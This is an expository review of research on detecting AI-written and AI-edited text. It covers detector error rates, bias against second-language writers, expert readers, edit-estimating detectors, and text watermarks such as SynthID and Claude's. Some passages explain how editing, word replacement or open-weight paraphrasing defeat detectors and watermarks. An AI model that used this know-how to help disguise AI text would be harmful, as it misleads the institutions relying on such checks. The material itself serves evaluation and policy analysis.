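Other studies have found that some of the same detectors make very few errors. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) collected 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news, blogs, novels, résumés and reviews, and had four models write a counterpart to each one. At a threshold of 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages and missed between 1.3% and 2.7% of the AI ones, depending on the model. GPTZero flagged 0.7% of the human passages and missed at most 2.9% of the AI ones. A third commercial detector, OriginalityAI, rarely flagged human text but missed 37% of the passages by Claude Opus 4. An open-source RoBERTa classifier flagged 95% of the human passages.

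A later test by the research group Epoch AI had a similar result. It used 495 human passages by 99 authors, all written before ChatGPT. The Decoder reported that Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them, that Originality.ai flagged 19, and that no detector missed more than 0.7% of plain AI-generated text. Pangram made no errors in 1,992 passages, so its true error rate on text of that kind is probably below about 0.15%, though not necessarily zero.

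These findings don't contradict the ones on polished text, because Jabarian and Imas didn't include passages that a person wrote and a model revised. The next table compares the studies. For Saha and colleagues, it uses the harder part of the test and counts only the label "AI". For Karr and colleagues, it uses the 2013–15 abstracts. There, "revised" means refined from the abstract alone, and "AI-written" means written from the article.

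| Study and detector | Untouched human text flagged | Human text revised by a model flagged | AI-written text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, Pangram | 0% | not tested | 97–99% |
| Saha and colleagues, Pangram | 0% | 3% | 97–99% |
| Karr and colleagues, Pangram | 0% | 64% | 97% |
| Jabarian and Imas, GPTZero | 0.7% | not tested | 97–99.8% |
| Saha and colleagues, GPTZero | 1% | 3% | 96% |
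| Karr and colleagues, GPTZero | 0% | 38% | 84% |

The studies' results are nearly the same for untouched text and, for Pangram, also match for AI-written text. They differ widely in the middle column. One likely reason is that the reviewers' polishing prompt told the model to preserve the text's structure, while the prompt for the abstracts invited a rewrite. The studies also turned scores into flags differently. Since version 3.0, Pangram has been based on EditLens, which estimates how much AI changed a text, so applying a cutoff of 0.5 to its score may reduce a measure of editing to a yes-or-no answer.

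Other results vary just as much. In *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, Du and Koga (2025) discuss Wang and colleagues' study of letters to a journal. Detectors classified 97% to 100% of the original letters as human. After ChatGPT had polished the letters, the detectors flagged 75% to 85% of them, though only 15% to 25% with high confidence. An error rate for polished text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the prompt, the model and the rule for flagging.

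Jabarian and Imas recognise that detectors can't yet tell at which stage of the writing someone used a model. They suggest that places such as schools set a strict cap on false positives, and expect that writers who use tools like Grammarly would then be unlikely to be flagged. The Grammarly result from Saha and colleagues fits that expectation, but the cap doesn't reliably protect people who polish their writing with a chatbot, because a cap set using untouched human text limits errors only on that kind of text. Saha and colleagues adjusted Fast-DetectGPT until it flagged no human reviews in a calibration set. It then flagged 0.2% of other human reviews, as intended, but 4.6% of polished ones, and caught only about 70% of the reviews written entirely by models. Anyone who wants to protect people who polish their work would have to set the cap using texts polished by the models those people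 use.

### People writing in a second language

In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on human-written essays for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as AI-generated, but were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity, probably because the writers used a smaller vocabulary. When ChatGPT enriched the essays' word choice, the detectors flagged them less often, even though AI had now been used.

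This finding shouldn't be applied to today's detectors without new tests. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, looked for the same effect in Czech. Non-native speakers' texts did not have lower perplexity than native speakers', and detectors from three families showed no systematic bias against non-native speakers. They also found that current detectors work well without relying on perplexity. The Czech results might not hold for English, where most of the disputes arise.

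The evidence for English is mixed. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin reported after the 2023 study that its own detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, which is below its recommended minimum. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* (Pratama, 2025) tested GPTZero, ZeroGPT and DetectGPT on scholarly abstracts, including some that models had improved, and found that errors disproportionately affected non-native speakers and certain disciplines.

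Park and colleagues had the largest collection, 135,389 documents that non-native speakers sent to a professional editing service. They ran 13 open detectors on the same documents from before ChatGPT, and the false positive rates ranged from zero to 100%. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT 25%, and an old RoBERTa classifier 93%. Some of the highest rates may come from the study's use of one fixed threshold for every detector. The study can't measure bias against non-native writers because it had no native writers for comparison, but it shows that second-language English doesn't necessarily set off a detector.

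Park and colleagues had each document from before and after a human editor improved it, so they could also measure the effect of polishing by a person rather than a model. Editing raised the share of documents that Fast-DetectGPT flagged from 25% to 32%, but lowered the share that MAGE, a classifier, flagged from 17% to 8%.

Even a detector with no bias on text written without AI can flag second-language writers more often, because they have more reason to ask a model for help. Suppose reviewers may use AI only to polish their reviews, and a detector flags 3% of polished reviews but no untouched ones. If 80% of second-language reviewers and 20% of native speakers polish their reviews, the detector will flag 2.4% of the first group and 0.6% of the second, although everyone followed the rules.

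### Expert readers

Some people can match the best software at detecting AI use when each text is written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired native English speakers to read nonfiction articles and judge whether a person or a model wrote each one. Four of the readers rarely used language models or didn't use them for writing. These four labeled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, yet they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5.

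The other five often used models for writing or editing. They had no special training and received no feedback. Across 300 articles, half of them AI-written, their majority vote was wrong only once, when it labeled an AI article as human. The vote stayed accurate even in batches where the researchers had paraphrased the AI articles or altered them to avoid detection. Of the detectors in the comparison, only Pangram came close to this accuracy.

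The experts were much less consistent individually. One recognised only 5 of 30 articles by o1-pro, an OpenAI model that was new at the time, apparently because this expert took an informal tone as a sign of a human author. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in one batch. An institution that relied on a single experienced reader, such as a teacher or an editor, could therefore do far worse than the panel. The panel was also expensive, at about $4,900 for annotating the 300 articles.

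Unlike most detectors, the readers could explain their decisions. They pointed most often to words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", followed by formulaic sentences and structures. An author can respond to reasons like these more easily than to a score alone. But a model that polished Marta's report could add the same words and sentence patterns. Russell and colleagues tested only articles written wholly by humans or wholly by AI.

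*Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms* reports a test in which human raters judged five kinds of text: human, lightly edited by AI, heavily edited by AI, AI-written from bullet points, and AI-written from scratch. The raters judged 19% of all the texts correctly, with 17% for the human texts and 23% for the lightly edited ones. The differences between the five kinds were not statistically significant.

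## Experiments with detectors that estimate how much AI changed

Some researchers have built detectors that estimate how much a model changed a text, which words it changed, or whether a person or a model wrote the draft. These estimates are closer to what the rules regulate than a yes-or-no answer is, but a text can still get the same score whether a person edited a model's draft or a model edited a person's.

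### Predicting the distance from an unseen original

Thai and colleagues, three of whom work for the detector company Pangram, trained their detector EditLens on pairs of texts. They collected reviews, news, stories and educational articles that people wrote before chatbots were available. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then edited these texts in response to prompts such as "Make this more formal", and also wrote a new counterpart to each human text.

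Since the researchers had both versions of every edited text, they could measure the distance between them. Their main measure is the cosine distance between the two versions' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This distance is small when the embeddings point in similar directions. The second measure counts the short phrases in the edited version that have no close match in the original. It ignores deletions, so it would record no change if a model cut every drawback from Marta's report.

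The researchers treated a cosine distance d of 0.03 or less as no AI editing, and a distance of 0.15 or more as full AI generation. (The cutoffs on the phrase measure were 0.06 and 0.72.) Between the two cutoffs, the rescaled distance is

(d − 0.03) / (0.15 − 0.03).

An edit with a distance of 0.06 therefore gets a value of 0.25, and one with a distance of 0.2 gets a value of 1, the same as a text that a model wrote from scratch. If a model rewrote Marta's report thoroughly enough, a detector that learned these values perfectly would give it the highest possible score, even if every idea in it was hers.

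The detector then learns to predict the distance from the edited text alone. The best-performing version assigns a probability to each of four bands of distance, and its score is the average of the bands' midpoints, weighted by those probabilities. The same middling score can therefore come from a high probability of moderate editing or from a probability split between light and heavy editing.

Thai and colleagues tested whether the distances match what people mean by "more editing". Three experienced readers saw 100 human texts, each with two AI-edited versions of similar length, and chose the version with more AI editing. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With cosine distance counted as a fourth reader, alpha was 0.67 when ties were left out and between 0.50 and 0.55 when they were included. So even a detector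 that predicted the distance perfectly would match expert judgement only moderately well.

### How well the estimates separate three kinds of text

For a three-way test, the researchers set two thresholds on each detector's score to divide texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated, except for GPTZero, which already has a "mixed" label. The Pangram model in this comparison was the older yes-or-no version. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for the three classes.

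| Detector | Macro-F1 | Human F1 | AI-edited F1 | AI-generated F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EditLens | 0.904 | 0.904 | 0.868 | 0.941 |
| GPTZero | 0.727 | 0.773 | 0.509 | 0.898 |
| Pangram (yes-or-no) | 0.695 | 0.764 | 0.432 | 0.890 |

EditLens had an advantage here because the test texts came from the same sources and models as its training texts, though the editing prompts were new. Its macro-F1 fell modestly, to 0.866 on emails, a genre absent from its training data, and to 0.850 on texts edited or written by a model that was also absent from that data. On APT-Eval's polished texts, its scores correlated much more strongly with the amount of change than Pangram's did (0.80 against 0.62).

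These figures are for a version with 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). The released versions, which institutions can download for free, are smaller and can perform much worse. Bao and colleagues found that the one based on RoBERTa had a macro-F1 of 0.881 on the standard test but only 0.674 on the emails.

Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested two of the released versions on a larger scale. They had three open-weight models edit about a thousand human texts using 31 of the EditLens prompts, which produced 273,420 edited texts. Both versions were good at telling edited texts from untouched ones, with AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.94. They were worse at telling edited human texts from AI-generated ones, with AUROCs of 0.85 and 0.71. Their detection rates on this second task were only 6.9% and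 10.6% at a 1% false positive rate.

The next table shows how the better of the two versions classified the edited texts, all of which began as human drafts. The first column gives the number of word changes as a share of the text's length.

| Amount changed | Classified as human | Classified as AI-edited | Classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 58% | 42% | 0.1% |
| 20–40% | 14% | 83% | 3% |
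| 40–60% | 5% | 78% | 18% |
| 60–80% | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| Over 80% | 3% | 50% | 47% |

These results are reassuring for people who use AI only for light corrections, since the detector classified almost none of their texts as AI-generated. Someone enforcing a ban on all AI use, however, would miss more than half of those texts. Heavily edited texts are harder to classify. In the 60–80% group, which contains about half of all the texts, the detector classified 39% as AI-generated, partly because it was trained to count a sufficiently thorough rewrite as full generation. The result also depended on which model edited the text. Across all amounts of change, the detector classified 40% of the texts edited by Llama as AI-generated, but only 12% of those edited by GPT-OSS.

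Other detectors may separate edited from generated text better than EditLens does. Shan and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on 14 stylometric features, which are measurable habits of writing such as word variety and sentence length. It told edited from generated texts with an AUROC of 0.98, and detected 78.5% at a 1% false positive rate. Models use a more varied vocabulary when they write from scratch than when they edit, so editing isn't simply a weaker form of generation. However, the classifier's training texts came from the same models and genres as the test texts, while EditLens's did not. The features also include length, and some generation prompts asked for a set number of words, so the classifier may be relying partly on length.

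### Finding the changed words

The client can't tell from a single score for a whole report whether the model reworked the background section or the recommendation. Bao and colleagues' detector, MixDetect, scores each word. Its training also starts with pairs of texts, which a program aligns word by word.

Suppose Marta wrote "The accounts show a fall in sales" and a model changed this to "The accounts reveal a marked decline in sales". The program first finds the words that match exactly: "The accounts", "a" and "in sales". Between these matches, it then pairs words with similar meanings in context, keeping the pairs in the same order in both sentences. Here it would pair "show" with "reveal" and "fall" with "decline". "Marked" matches nothing in the original, so the program counts it as an insertion.

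Using only the edited text, the detector learns to predict the probability that AI editing affected each word and how large any change was. Bao and colleagues train the second prediction only on changed words, because otherwise it would partly repeat the first. Multiplying the two predictions gives the word's score. Averages over the whole text give the editing scope, intensity and overall magnitude.

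MixDetect is fairly good at finding changed words, with an AUROC of 0.885. But this figure is based on words pooled from many texts, so the detector can do well partly by recognising which texts a model edited. Average precision, which summarises how often the words ranked most likely to be changed really were, was 0.84 for the pooled words and 0.68 when Bao and colleagues calculated it within each text and then averaged the results. Performance will probably be closer to 0.68 for someone who wants to know which sentences in one report a model changed.

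The size of a change is much harder to predict. For substituted words, the correlation between predicted and actual intensity was only 0.384. The size of a substitution depends on the original word, which is no longer in the text. "The accounts reveal a decline" looks the same whether Marta originally wrote "show" or "hide", though only replacing "hide" reverses her meaning. Predictions averaged over whole texts were more accurate, with correlations of 0.640 for intensity and 0.878 for scope. A rule that limits how many words AI may change would therefore be easier to check than one that limits how much it may change them.

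Researchers tested both detectors on edits by Grammarly. Thai and colleagues applied nine of its standard commands to 197 human texts. Grammarly declined a few requests, leaving 1,768 edited versions. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest EditLens scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. MixDetect's overall score was higher for the edited version than for the original in 99.5% of pairs. Its separate predictions of scope and intensity also varied sensibly. Requests for more detail or description mainly raised scope, while "Paraphrase it" raised intensity by a relatively large amount. These results support using such scores to distinguish proofreading from rewriting when a person wrote the original, but they don't help establish whether a person wrote it.

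MixDetect and EditLens scores for the same texts have a rank correlation above 0.9, but they shouldn't count as independent evidence because Bao and colleagues trained MixDetect on the EditLens data. If that data represents some group of writers poorly, both detectors may make the same mistakes on their texts.

### When a person edits a model's draft

A score for AI editing should not rise just because someone revised their own work. Bao and colleagues checked this with 86 essays that people had revised without AI. The average MixDetect score was 0.01087 before revision and 0.01089 after. AI-edited versions of the same essays averaged 0.594, and each scored higher than both human versions. The detector was responding to traces of AI, not to revision in general.

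A person can lower the score of an AI draft by editing it. Thai and colleagues tested EditLens on BEEMO, a dataset in which experts edited responses written by models. The score fell in 88.9% of the texts, by an average of 0.33 (± 0.30). By comparison, one round of AI editing raised the score of human texts by an average of 0.38.

Suppose Marta's draft scores 0 and Jonas's AI draft scores 1. An average AI edit would raise Marta's score to 0.38, and an average human edit would lower Jonas's to 0.67, still well above hers. But the size of the fall varied a great deal. If Jonas's editing lowered his score by 0.63, which is within the ± 0.30 range, his report would score 0.37, slightly less than Marta's. A client who used the scores to decide which of them had written their own report could easily choose the wrong person.

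The fall isn't an error if the score is meant to measure how much of a model's writing remains, because Jonas did replace some of it. The problem comes from using one number for two opposite editing histories.

MixDetect's scores also fell on BEEMO, though less consistently. The version trained only on human and AI-edited texts gave lower scores to 66.5% of the responses after human editing, with an average fall of 0.07. The two BEEMO results aren't directly comparable, because Thai and colleagues used only open-ended responses, leaving out tasks such as summarising, in which the model had started from a human text.

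The effect on MixDetect was clearer in LAMP, a collection of AI-written passages that professional writers had improved. The score fell in 96.8% of these passages, and it fell further in passages with larger edits. The average word score fell by 0.31 inside the regions that LAMP marks as edited, but also by 0.11 outside them. A word's score depends on the surrounding text, so it can change even if the word doesn't. A highlighted word is therefore weak evidence that a model chose it.

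Having a second model revise the draft disguises its origin less well. When models edited AI-written texts, the average EditLens score fell by only 0.05, and MixDetect's average score rose. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) similarly summarises the BEEMO findings, saying that expert editing makes AI text harder to detect, while editing by a model doesn't make it pass as human. *DETree* (2025), which tested a detector on many kinds of collaboration, found that mixed texts had stronger traces of AI than of people. Jonas's edited report may therefore still be recognisable as partly AI-written, but Marta's polished one may be too.

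### Tracing the creator through the structure

A detector can tell Marta's report from Jonas's only if evidence of who wrote the draft survives editing. Some classifiers that sort mixed text into types aren't designed to make this distinction. The classifier in *Real, Fake, or Manipulated?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, sorts text into human, AI-generated, AI-polished and AI-translated. These categories would help with rules that treat translation differently from polishing, but none covers an AI draft that a person edited.

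RACE, the detector that Li and colleagues designed, does include that category. To identify a text's creator, it examines how the text's points connect, using Rhetorical Structure Theory, a method linguists developed in the 1980s. The method divides a text into short units and labels the relations between them. In "The auditor reports that sales fell because the warehouse closed", "because the warehouse closed" gives the cause of "that sales fell", and "The auditor reports" attributes both to the auditor. Repeating this for larger and larger stretches of text produces a tree that covers the whole document.

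Li and colleagues found that people used relatively more relations of attribution and time, while models used more elaboration and cause. These patterns partly survived editing. The researchers compared the mix of relations in different versions of the same texts, using a similarity score that is 1 when the proportions are identical. Human-edited AI drafts had an average similarity of 0.95 to the unedited drafts, but only 0.86 to the original human texts. The difference was smaller for AI-polished texts, which had a similarity of 0.92 to the human originals and 0.89 to the AI-written texts. Polishing seems to have made their structure somewhat more like a model's.

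RACE combines the tree with the wording of each unit. A neural network passes this information along the branches, treating each kind of relation differently, and classifies the text from what reaches the root. The next table shows the share of each class that RACE detected at a 1% false positive rate. The humanized class includes AI drafts edited by either a grammar tool or a person.

| Kind of text | Random split | Stricter split |
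|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| Human draft polished by AI | 83.6% | 86.3% |
| AI-written | 74.2% | 75.2% |
| AI draft humanized | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| Average | 83.1% | 81.9% |

The random split assigned individual texts to training or testing, so a human essay could be in the training data while its polished version was in the test set. The detector might then use what it had learned about that essay. The stricter split keeps all versions of one base text together, so its results are a better guide to performance on a new document. Under the stricter split, RACE did about as well as before on three of the classes but missed a third of the humanized texts. The estimate for that class is the least certain, since the random split's test set contained only 202 humanized texts.

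The 1% limit is less protective than it sounds because Li and colleagues applied it to all the non-humanized classes together, not to each one separately. With the random split, 2,998 test texts were not humanized, so the detector could wrongly flag about 30 of them as humanized and stay within the limit. If all 30 were among the 801 polished texts, the false positive rate for people like Marta would be about 3.7%. It could also be much lower if most of the wrongly flagged texts came from other classes.

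Discourse structure contributed less to RACE's performance than the design might suggest. When Li and colleagues removed the labels for different kinds of discourse relation, the share of polished texts RACE caught fell from 83.6% to 78.2%, and the share of humanized texts it caught fell only from 75.4% to 74.9%. Much of the evidence RACE uses must therefore come from the wording or from the shape of the discourse tree.

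RACE's performance also depended heavily on genre. In another test, Li and colleagues trained it on three genres and tested it on a fourth. At the 1% limit, it caught an average of 76% for scientific abstracts, 60% for essays, 44% for news and 31% for a category labelled "Writing". The dataset has no consultants' reports, so the figures in the table probably overstate how well RACE would do on Marta's and Jonas's reports. Li and colleagues advise against acting on RACE's predictions without a manual check.

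### Prompted edits and real writing sessions

Most of these experiments start with a finished text, apply one editing prompt and compare the result with the original. This gives researchers an exact record of what changed, which they need to train and score the detectors. But people editing with AI often ask for several changes, reject some and rewrite others. Most of the editing models date from 2024 and 2025, and RACE used a model as old as GPT-3.5. The results above therefore don't show how well these detectors measure edits by the leading models of late 2026.

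Even the human originals in such studies may be unusual. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* points out that the participants write without a brief, required sections or a set length, while a consultant's report has all three. If these requirements make human writing more uniform, they might also make it look more like a model's before AI has changed anything.

Repeated AI editing has had mixed effects on detection. Thai and colleagues had AI edit human texts five times, and the average EditLens score rose after every edit. *Operation-Guided Progressive Human-to-AI Text Transformation Benchmark* (Bsharat, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test in which a model revised each text eight times, covering more of its sentences each time. In that test, other detectors often had more trouble with the partly edited versions than with either the originals or the fully edited texts. For example,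 Fast-DetectGPT flagged 19.7% of student essays after AI had revised 15% of the sentences, but only 7.9% after it had revised half of them. The type of edit may explain some of this, because the halfway version always involved shortening sentences.

Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, came closer to ordinary writing. They recorded 99 people producing more than 350 texts in an editor with a built-in model. The writers could ask it to continue or revise their text, and accept or reject its suggestions. The models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The dataset, AITDNA, labels each word as human, AI or mixed, and keeps the prompt behind every AI contribution.

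Dycke and colleagues concluded that earlier datasets don't represent how people naturally write with AI, and that detectors often work well only for particular definitions of AI-generated text. For example, a report in which a model supplied 40% of the words counts as AI-generated if the threshold is 30%, but as human-written if it is 50%. Their calculation doesn't count words of mixed origin towards the AI share, so a report that a person wrote and a model corrected throughout could have an AI share of zero.

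One of their definitions is based on the prompt that produced each AI-generated sentence. Many rules work in a similar way, since they may allow "fix the grammar" but not "write the analysis". The researchers could apply this definition because they had recorded the prompts, but a client with only the finished report would have to guess them.

*Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) reports that no public dataset captures people pasting in a model's text wholesale and then editing it lightly, which is how Jonas works. The study therefore had to use simulated sessions, in which pasted text made up 90% to 98% of each document. The evidence on human-edited AI drafts comes largely from experts and professional writers who set out to improve them. Someone who only wants to hand in a report may change much less, which would leave more of the model's wording to detect. Or they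 may deliberately change the phrases that detectors respond to.

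## Watermarks in text that is part human and part AI

Detectors look for habits that a model happens to have. A watermark is a pattern that the provider adds deliberately, by changing how the model chooses between words that would do about equally well. Someone with the provider's secret key can test for the pattern without knowing how people or models usually write. (Some people also use "watermark" for hidden instructions in papers sent to reviewers, which is a different technique.)

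### Marking a text through its word choices

A language model normally gives every possible next word a probability and draws one at random. *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways to build a watermark into this draw. (A different Li and colleagues built the RACE detector.) In each, a cryptographic function turns a secret key and the last few words into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. These numbers influence which word comes next. A checker with the key can recompute them from the finished text and test whether the words fit them.

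In the green-red list method, the numbers split the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all words, and a red list. The split changes at every step. The model multiplies the probability of each green word by a constant e^δ, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the model is equally likely to write that sales "fell" or "dropped", and only "fell" is green. With δ = 2, the probability of "fell" rises from 50% to 88%.

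The checker counts the green words, g, among the n words of the text and calculates

z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1−γ)).

The numerator is the number of green words beyond what chance would produce, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. If γ is 0.5, a 400-word text would have about 200 green words by chance, with a standard deviation of 10. If it has 260, z is 6. An unmarked text would have a z that high about one time in a billion.

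The Gumbel-max method uses the key and the preceding words to give each word w in the vocabulary a number U_w between 0 and 1, without favouring any list. The model then picks the word with the highest log(U_w)/P_w, where P_w is the word's ordinary probability. Suppose "show" has a probability of 0.6 and a number of 0.5, while "indicate" has a probability of 0.4 and a number of 0.7. The values are −1.16 and −0.89, so the model writes "indicate". Over many keys, it would still write "show" 60% of the time, which is why statisticians call this watermark unbiased.

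The checker looks up the number of each word in the text. Someone who writes without the key picks words with high and low numbers equally often, so the numbers average about 0.5. A marked word tends to have a high number, because a high number made it more likely to be chosen. If the model was choosing between two equally likely words, the chosen word's number averages 0.67.

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024, also leaves the average probabilities unchanged. The model draws several candidate words from its usual distribution and chooses one through a knockout tournament. In each round, the key gives every candidate a score, and the higher-scoring word in each pair advances. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude uses a version of this method.

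A watermark test has one big advantage over a detector that relies on style, which is that its false positive rate on unmarked text can be calculated mathematically instead of estimated from a sample of human writing that may leave people out. A checker who flagged texts with a z above 4 would wrongly flag about 1 in 30,000 unmarked texts, whether or not the author was writing in a second language. This rate holds only if the checker counts repeated phrases once, because the same words in the same context always get the same result. United Nations University also notes that false positives on unmarked human writing are less likely than people might expect. The 1 in 30,000 figure doesn't cover a human draft that a model polished, because that draft may contain real marks.

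Predictable words weaken the watermark's signal. In Anthropic's example, a sentence names Isaac Newton's most famous work as "Principia…", and only "Mathematica" can follow, so the watermark has no choice to influence. In the green-red method with δ = 2, a red word with a 99% probability will still appear 93% of the time if every alternative is green. In the Gumbel-max method, the number assigned to a word that was certain to appear is as random as it would be in human text. Code has many predictable words, and Anthropic expects it to carry a weaker watermark than most prose, though comments can carry one.

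Short texts are also hard to test. If 70% of a model's words are green and γ is 0.5, a typical text has a z of 2.8 at 50 words and 5.7 at 200 words.

### Estimating the marked share

A high z shows that some of the text is marked, but not how much. Suppose again that 260 of 400 words are green and γ is 0.5. If 200 words are marked and 80% of them are green, they contribute 160 green words and the other 200 contribute about 100. If 300 words are marked and 70% of them are green, they contribute 210 and the other 100 contribute about 50, for the same total of about 260.

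The same count fits any marked share from 30%, if every marked word is green, to 100%, if 65% of them are. That range is 70 percentage points wide, so any single estimate could be off by at least 35 points. A longer text wouldn't narrow the range. The checker could work out the share if they knew how often marked words were green, but that depends on how predictable each word was to the model, which depends on a prompt the checker usually doesn't have. Li and colleagues proved that the share is non-identifiable for green-red watermarks. When they tried three estimators on such text, one often returned zero and the other two returned nearly 100%, whatever the true share was.

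Gumbel-max numbers contain more information, because marked words rarely have very low numbers. Suppose half of a 400-word text is marked, and each marked word was a choice between two equally likely options. An unmarked word has a 10% chance of a number below 0.1, while a marked word has only a 1% chance, since both options would need numbers that low. The text should have about 22 words below 0.1, compared with 40 in an unmarked text of the same length. A simple estimate of the marked share is 1 − 22/40, or 45%.

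This estimate is slightly below the true 50% because a few of the 22 words are marked. A cutoff of 0.01 would nearly remove this bias, but only about two words would then fall below it on average, so the estimate would vary a lot by chance. Li and colleagues' best estimator avoids this trade-off by using all the numbers. It corrects for how marked words usually score, which the checker learns in advance from fully marked text by a comparable open model.

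The proof that the share is identifiable requires the numbers to be continuous rather than just green or red. Very low numbers must become vanishingly rare among marked words compared with unmarked ones, and the model must never have given any next word a probability of 1. The marked share should also be roughly constant throughout the text, which it would not be if Jonas rewrote the opening of a model's report and left the rest alone.

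Words that the model was almost certain of can meet these conditions and still make the estimate too low. Suppose a model wrote all 400 words of a text but was 99% sure of 200 of them. Those 200 words would have numbers below 0.1 almost as often as unmarked words do, so the simple estimate of the marked share would be about 47% instead of 100%. The better estimator can correct for this only if the text it learned from was about as predictable as the text being tested.

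Li and colleagues tested the estimators on news and scientific text from three open models. At each step, the model applied the watermark with a set probability and otherwise drew the word normally. The table shows how many percentage points the best estimator was from the true share, on average, for the Gumbel-max watermark. A lower temperature makes a model's choices less random and so more predictable.

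| Model | News, temperature 1 | News, temperature 0.7 | Scientific text, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 0.4 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| OPT-13B | 0.5 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 0.4 | 7.5 | 1.5 |

The errors were small, but they became 5 to 19 times as large when the news text was more predictable. Estimating the share of marked words was also much easier than locating them. A method that labelled each word as marked or unmarked and then averaged the labels was off by 20 to 26 percentage points on the news text at temperature 1.

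A checker with a single short document should expect larger errors, because quadrupling the text's length only halves the smallest achievable error. Under Li and colleagues' formula, if half of a 400-word text is marked and each marked word was a choice between two equally likely options, even the best estimate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, compared with about 2.5 for a 4,000-word report. Li and colleagues didn't test SynthID-Text, so their results don't show how well anyone could estimate the marked share of Claude's or Gemini's text.

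### Polished, translated and retyped text

Even a perfect estimate of the marked share wouldn't measure how much of the text AI contributed. Suppose a model polishes Marta's 400-word summary and changes 40 words. It writes out a new copy instead of editing her file in place, so it generates all 400 words, including the 360 that she chose. Li and colleagues' framework treats every word that a watermarking model generates as marked, so the marked share is 100%, though the model changed only 10% of the words.

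The signal would be much weaker than that suggests, because a model copying text gives most of the words a probability near 1. With a green-red watermark, about half of the 360 copied words would be green by chance. If 70% of the 40 changed words were green, the total would be about 208 and the z-score only 0.8. If the model had composed all 400 words, with 70% of them green, the total would be about 280 and the z-score 8.

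An estimator trained on ordinary marked text would therefore probably treat most of the copied words as unmarked and return a share much closer to 10%. That result would be a rough estimate of editing scope, the share of words that AI changed. But words that the model kept can also carry the mark. If the model could have replaced Marta's "show" with "reveal" and the key happened to favour "show", her own word would count as evidence of a watermark. The more freedom the prompt gives the model to rewrite, the more often this could happen.

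Anthropic writes that a request to correct only grammar and punctuation might leave too few changes to detect, and that the signal grows as Claude makes more choices. It doesn't give detection rates for different amounts of editing. Li and colleagues started with fully marked text and randomly replaced, inserted or deleted words. For the Gumbel-max watermark, their best estimator was off by about 0.1 points after replacements, 0.2 to 0.8 after insertions, and 4 to 7 after deletions. They didn't test polishing. Their edits are closer to what Jonas does than to what Marta does, though people don't choose the words they edit at random.

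Those small errors also apply to the share of words whose marks survive, which can be much lower than the share the model chose. The watermark combines its key with the preceding words, so changing one word also disrupts the test for the words that follow it. Suppose the watermark uses the previous four words and Jonas replaces every tenth word of a model's report. Each replacement destroys the mark on that word and the next four, so only half of the marks survive, though the model chose 90% of the words. If he replaces every fifth word, none survive.

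If Marta writes her report in her first language and Claude translates it, Claude chooses every English word, and Anthropic confirms that the translation carries a watermark. A report that Claude writes for Jonas from the company's accounts also carries one. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish "Claude wrote this" from "Claude heavily edited this".

The watermark also disappears if someone puts the model's argument into their own words. A watermark is evidence of who chose the wording, so it might help a checker enforce a limit on AI-written prose, but not a rule about who did the analysis.

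### Who adds watermarks and who can test for them

Google has watermarked Gemini's text with SynthID since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Anthropic followed with Claude in August 2026. Stanciuc (2026) describes Anthropic as one of the first large developers to set out how it would comply with the EU's marking rules, in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide*. Anthropic applies the watermark in every country because it doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it to one region.

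Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models with text watermarks, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The watermark may be unreliable in six of the older models if the user changes the temperature or similar settings. Anthropic expects other large developers to introduce their own watermarks under the same European code of practice. Li and colleagues report that OpenAI has implemented the Gumbel-max watermark internally, but ChatGPT's public output may not carry it.

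Each provider has its own key. Anthropic's test can only estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a text, so Jonas could pass it by using another company's model. A client who wanted to rule out AI would have to run every provider's test, and would still miss text from models that have no watermark.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, are especially hard to watermark. The watermark depends on the software that selects each word, and people who run the model on their own computers control that software. They can leave the watermark out, or use the model to paraphrase watermarked text from another provider. Anthropic expects some of its watermark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite.

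Most people can't run watermark tests. Stellman (2026) reports in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI labs tightly control their detectors and keys. The labs have good reason to do this, because someone with the key could add a convincing watermark to text that a person wrote, and someone with unlimited access to a detector could edit a text until the detector no longer found a watermark.

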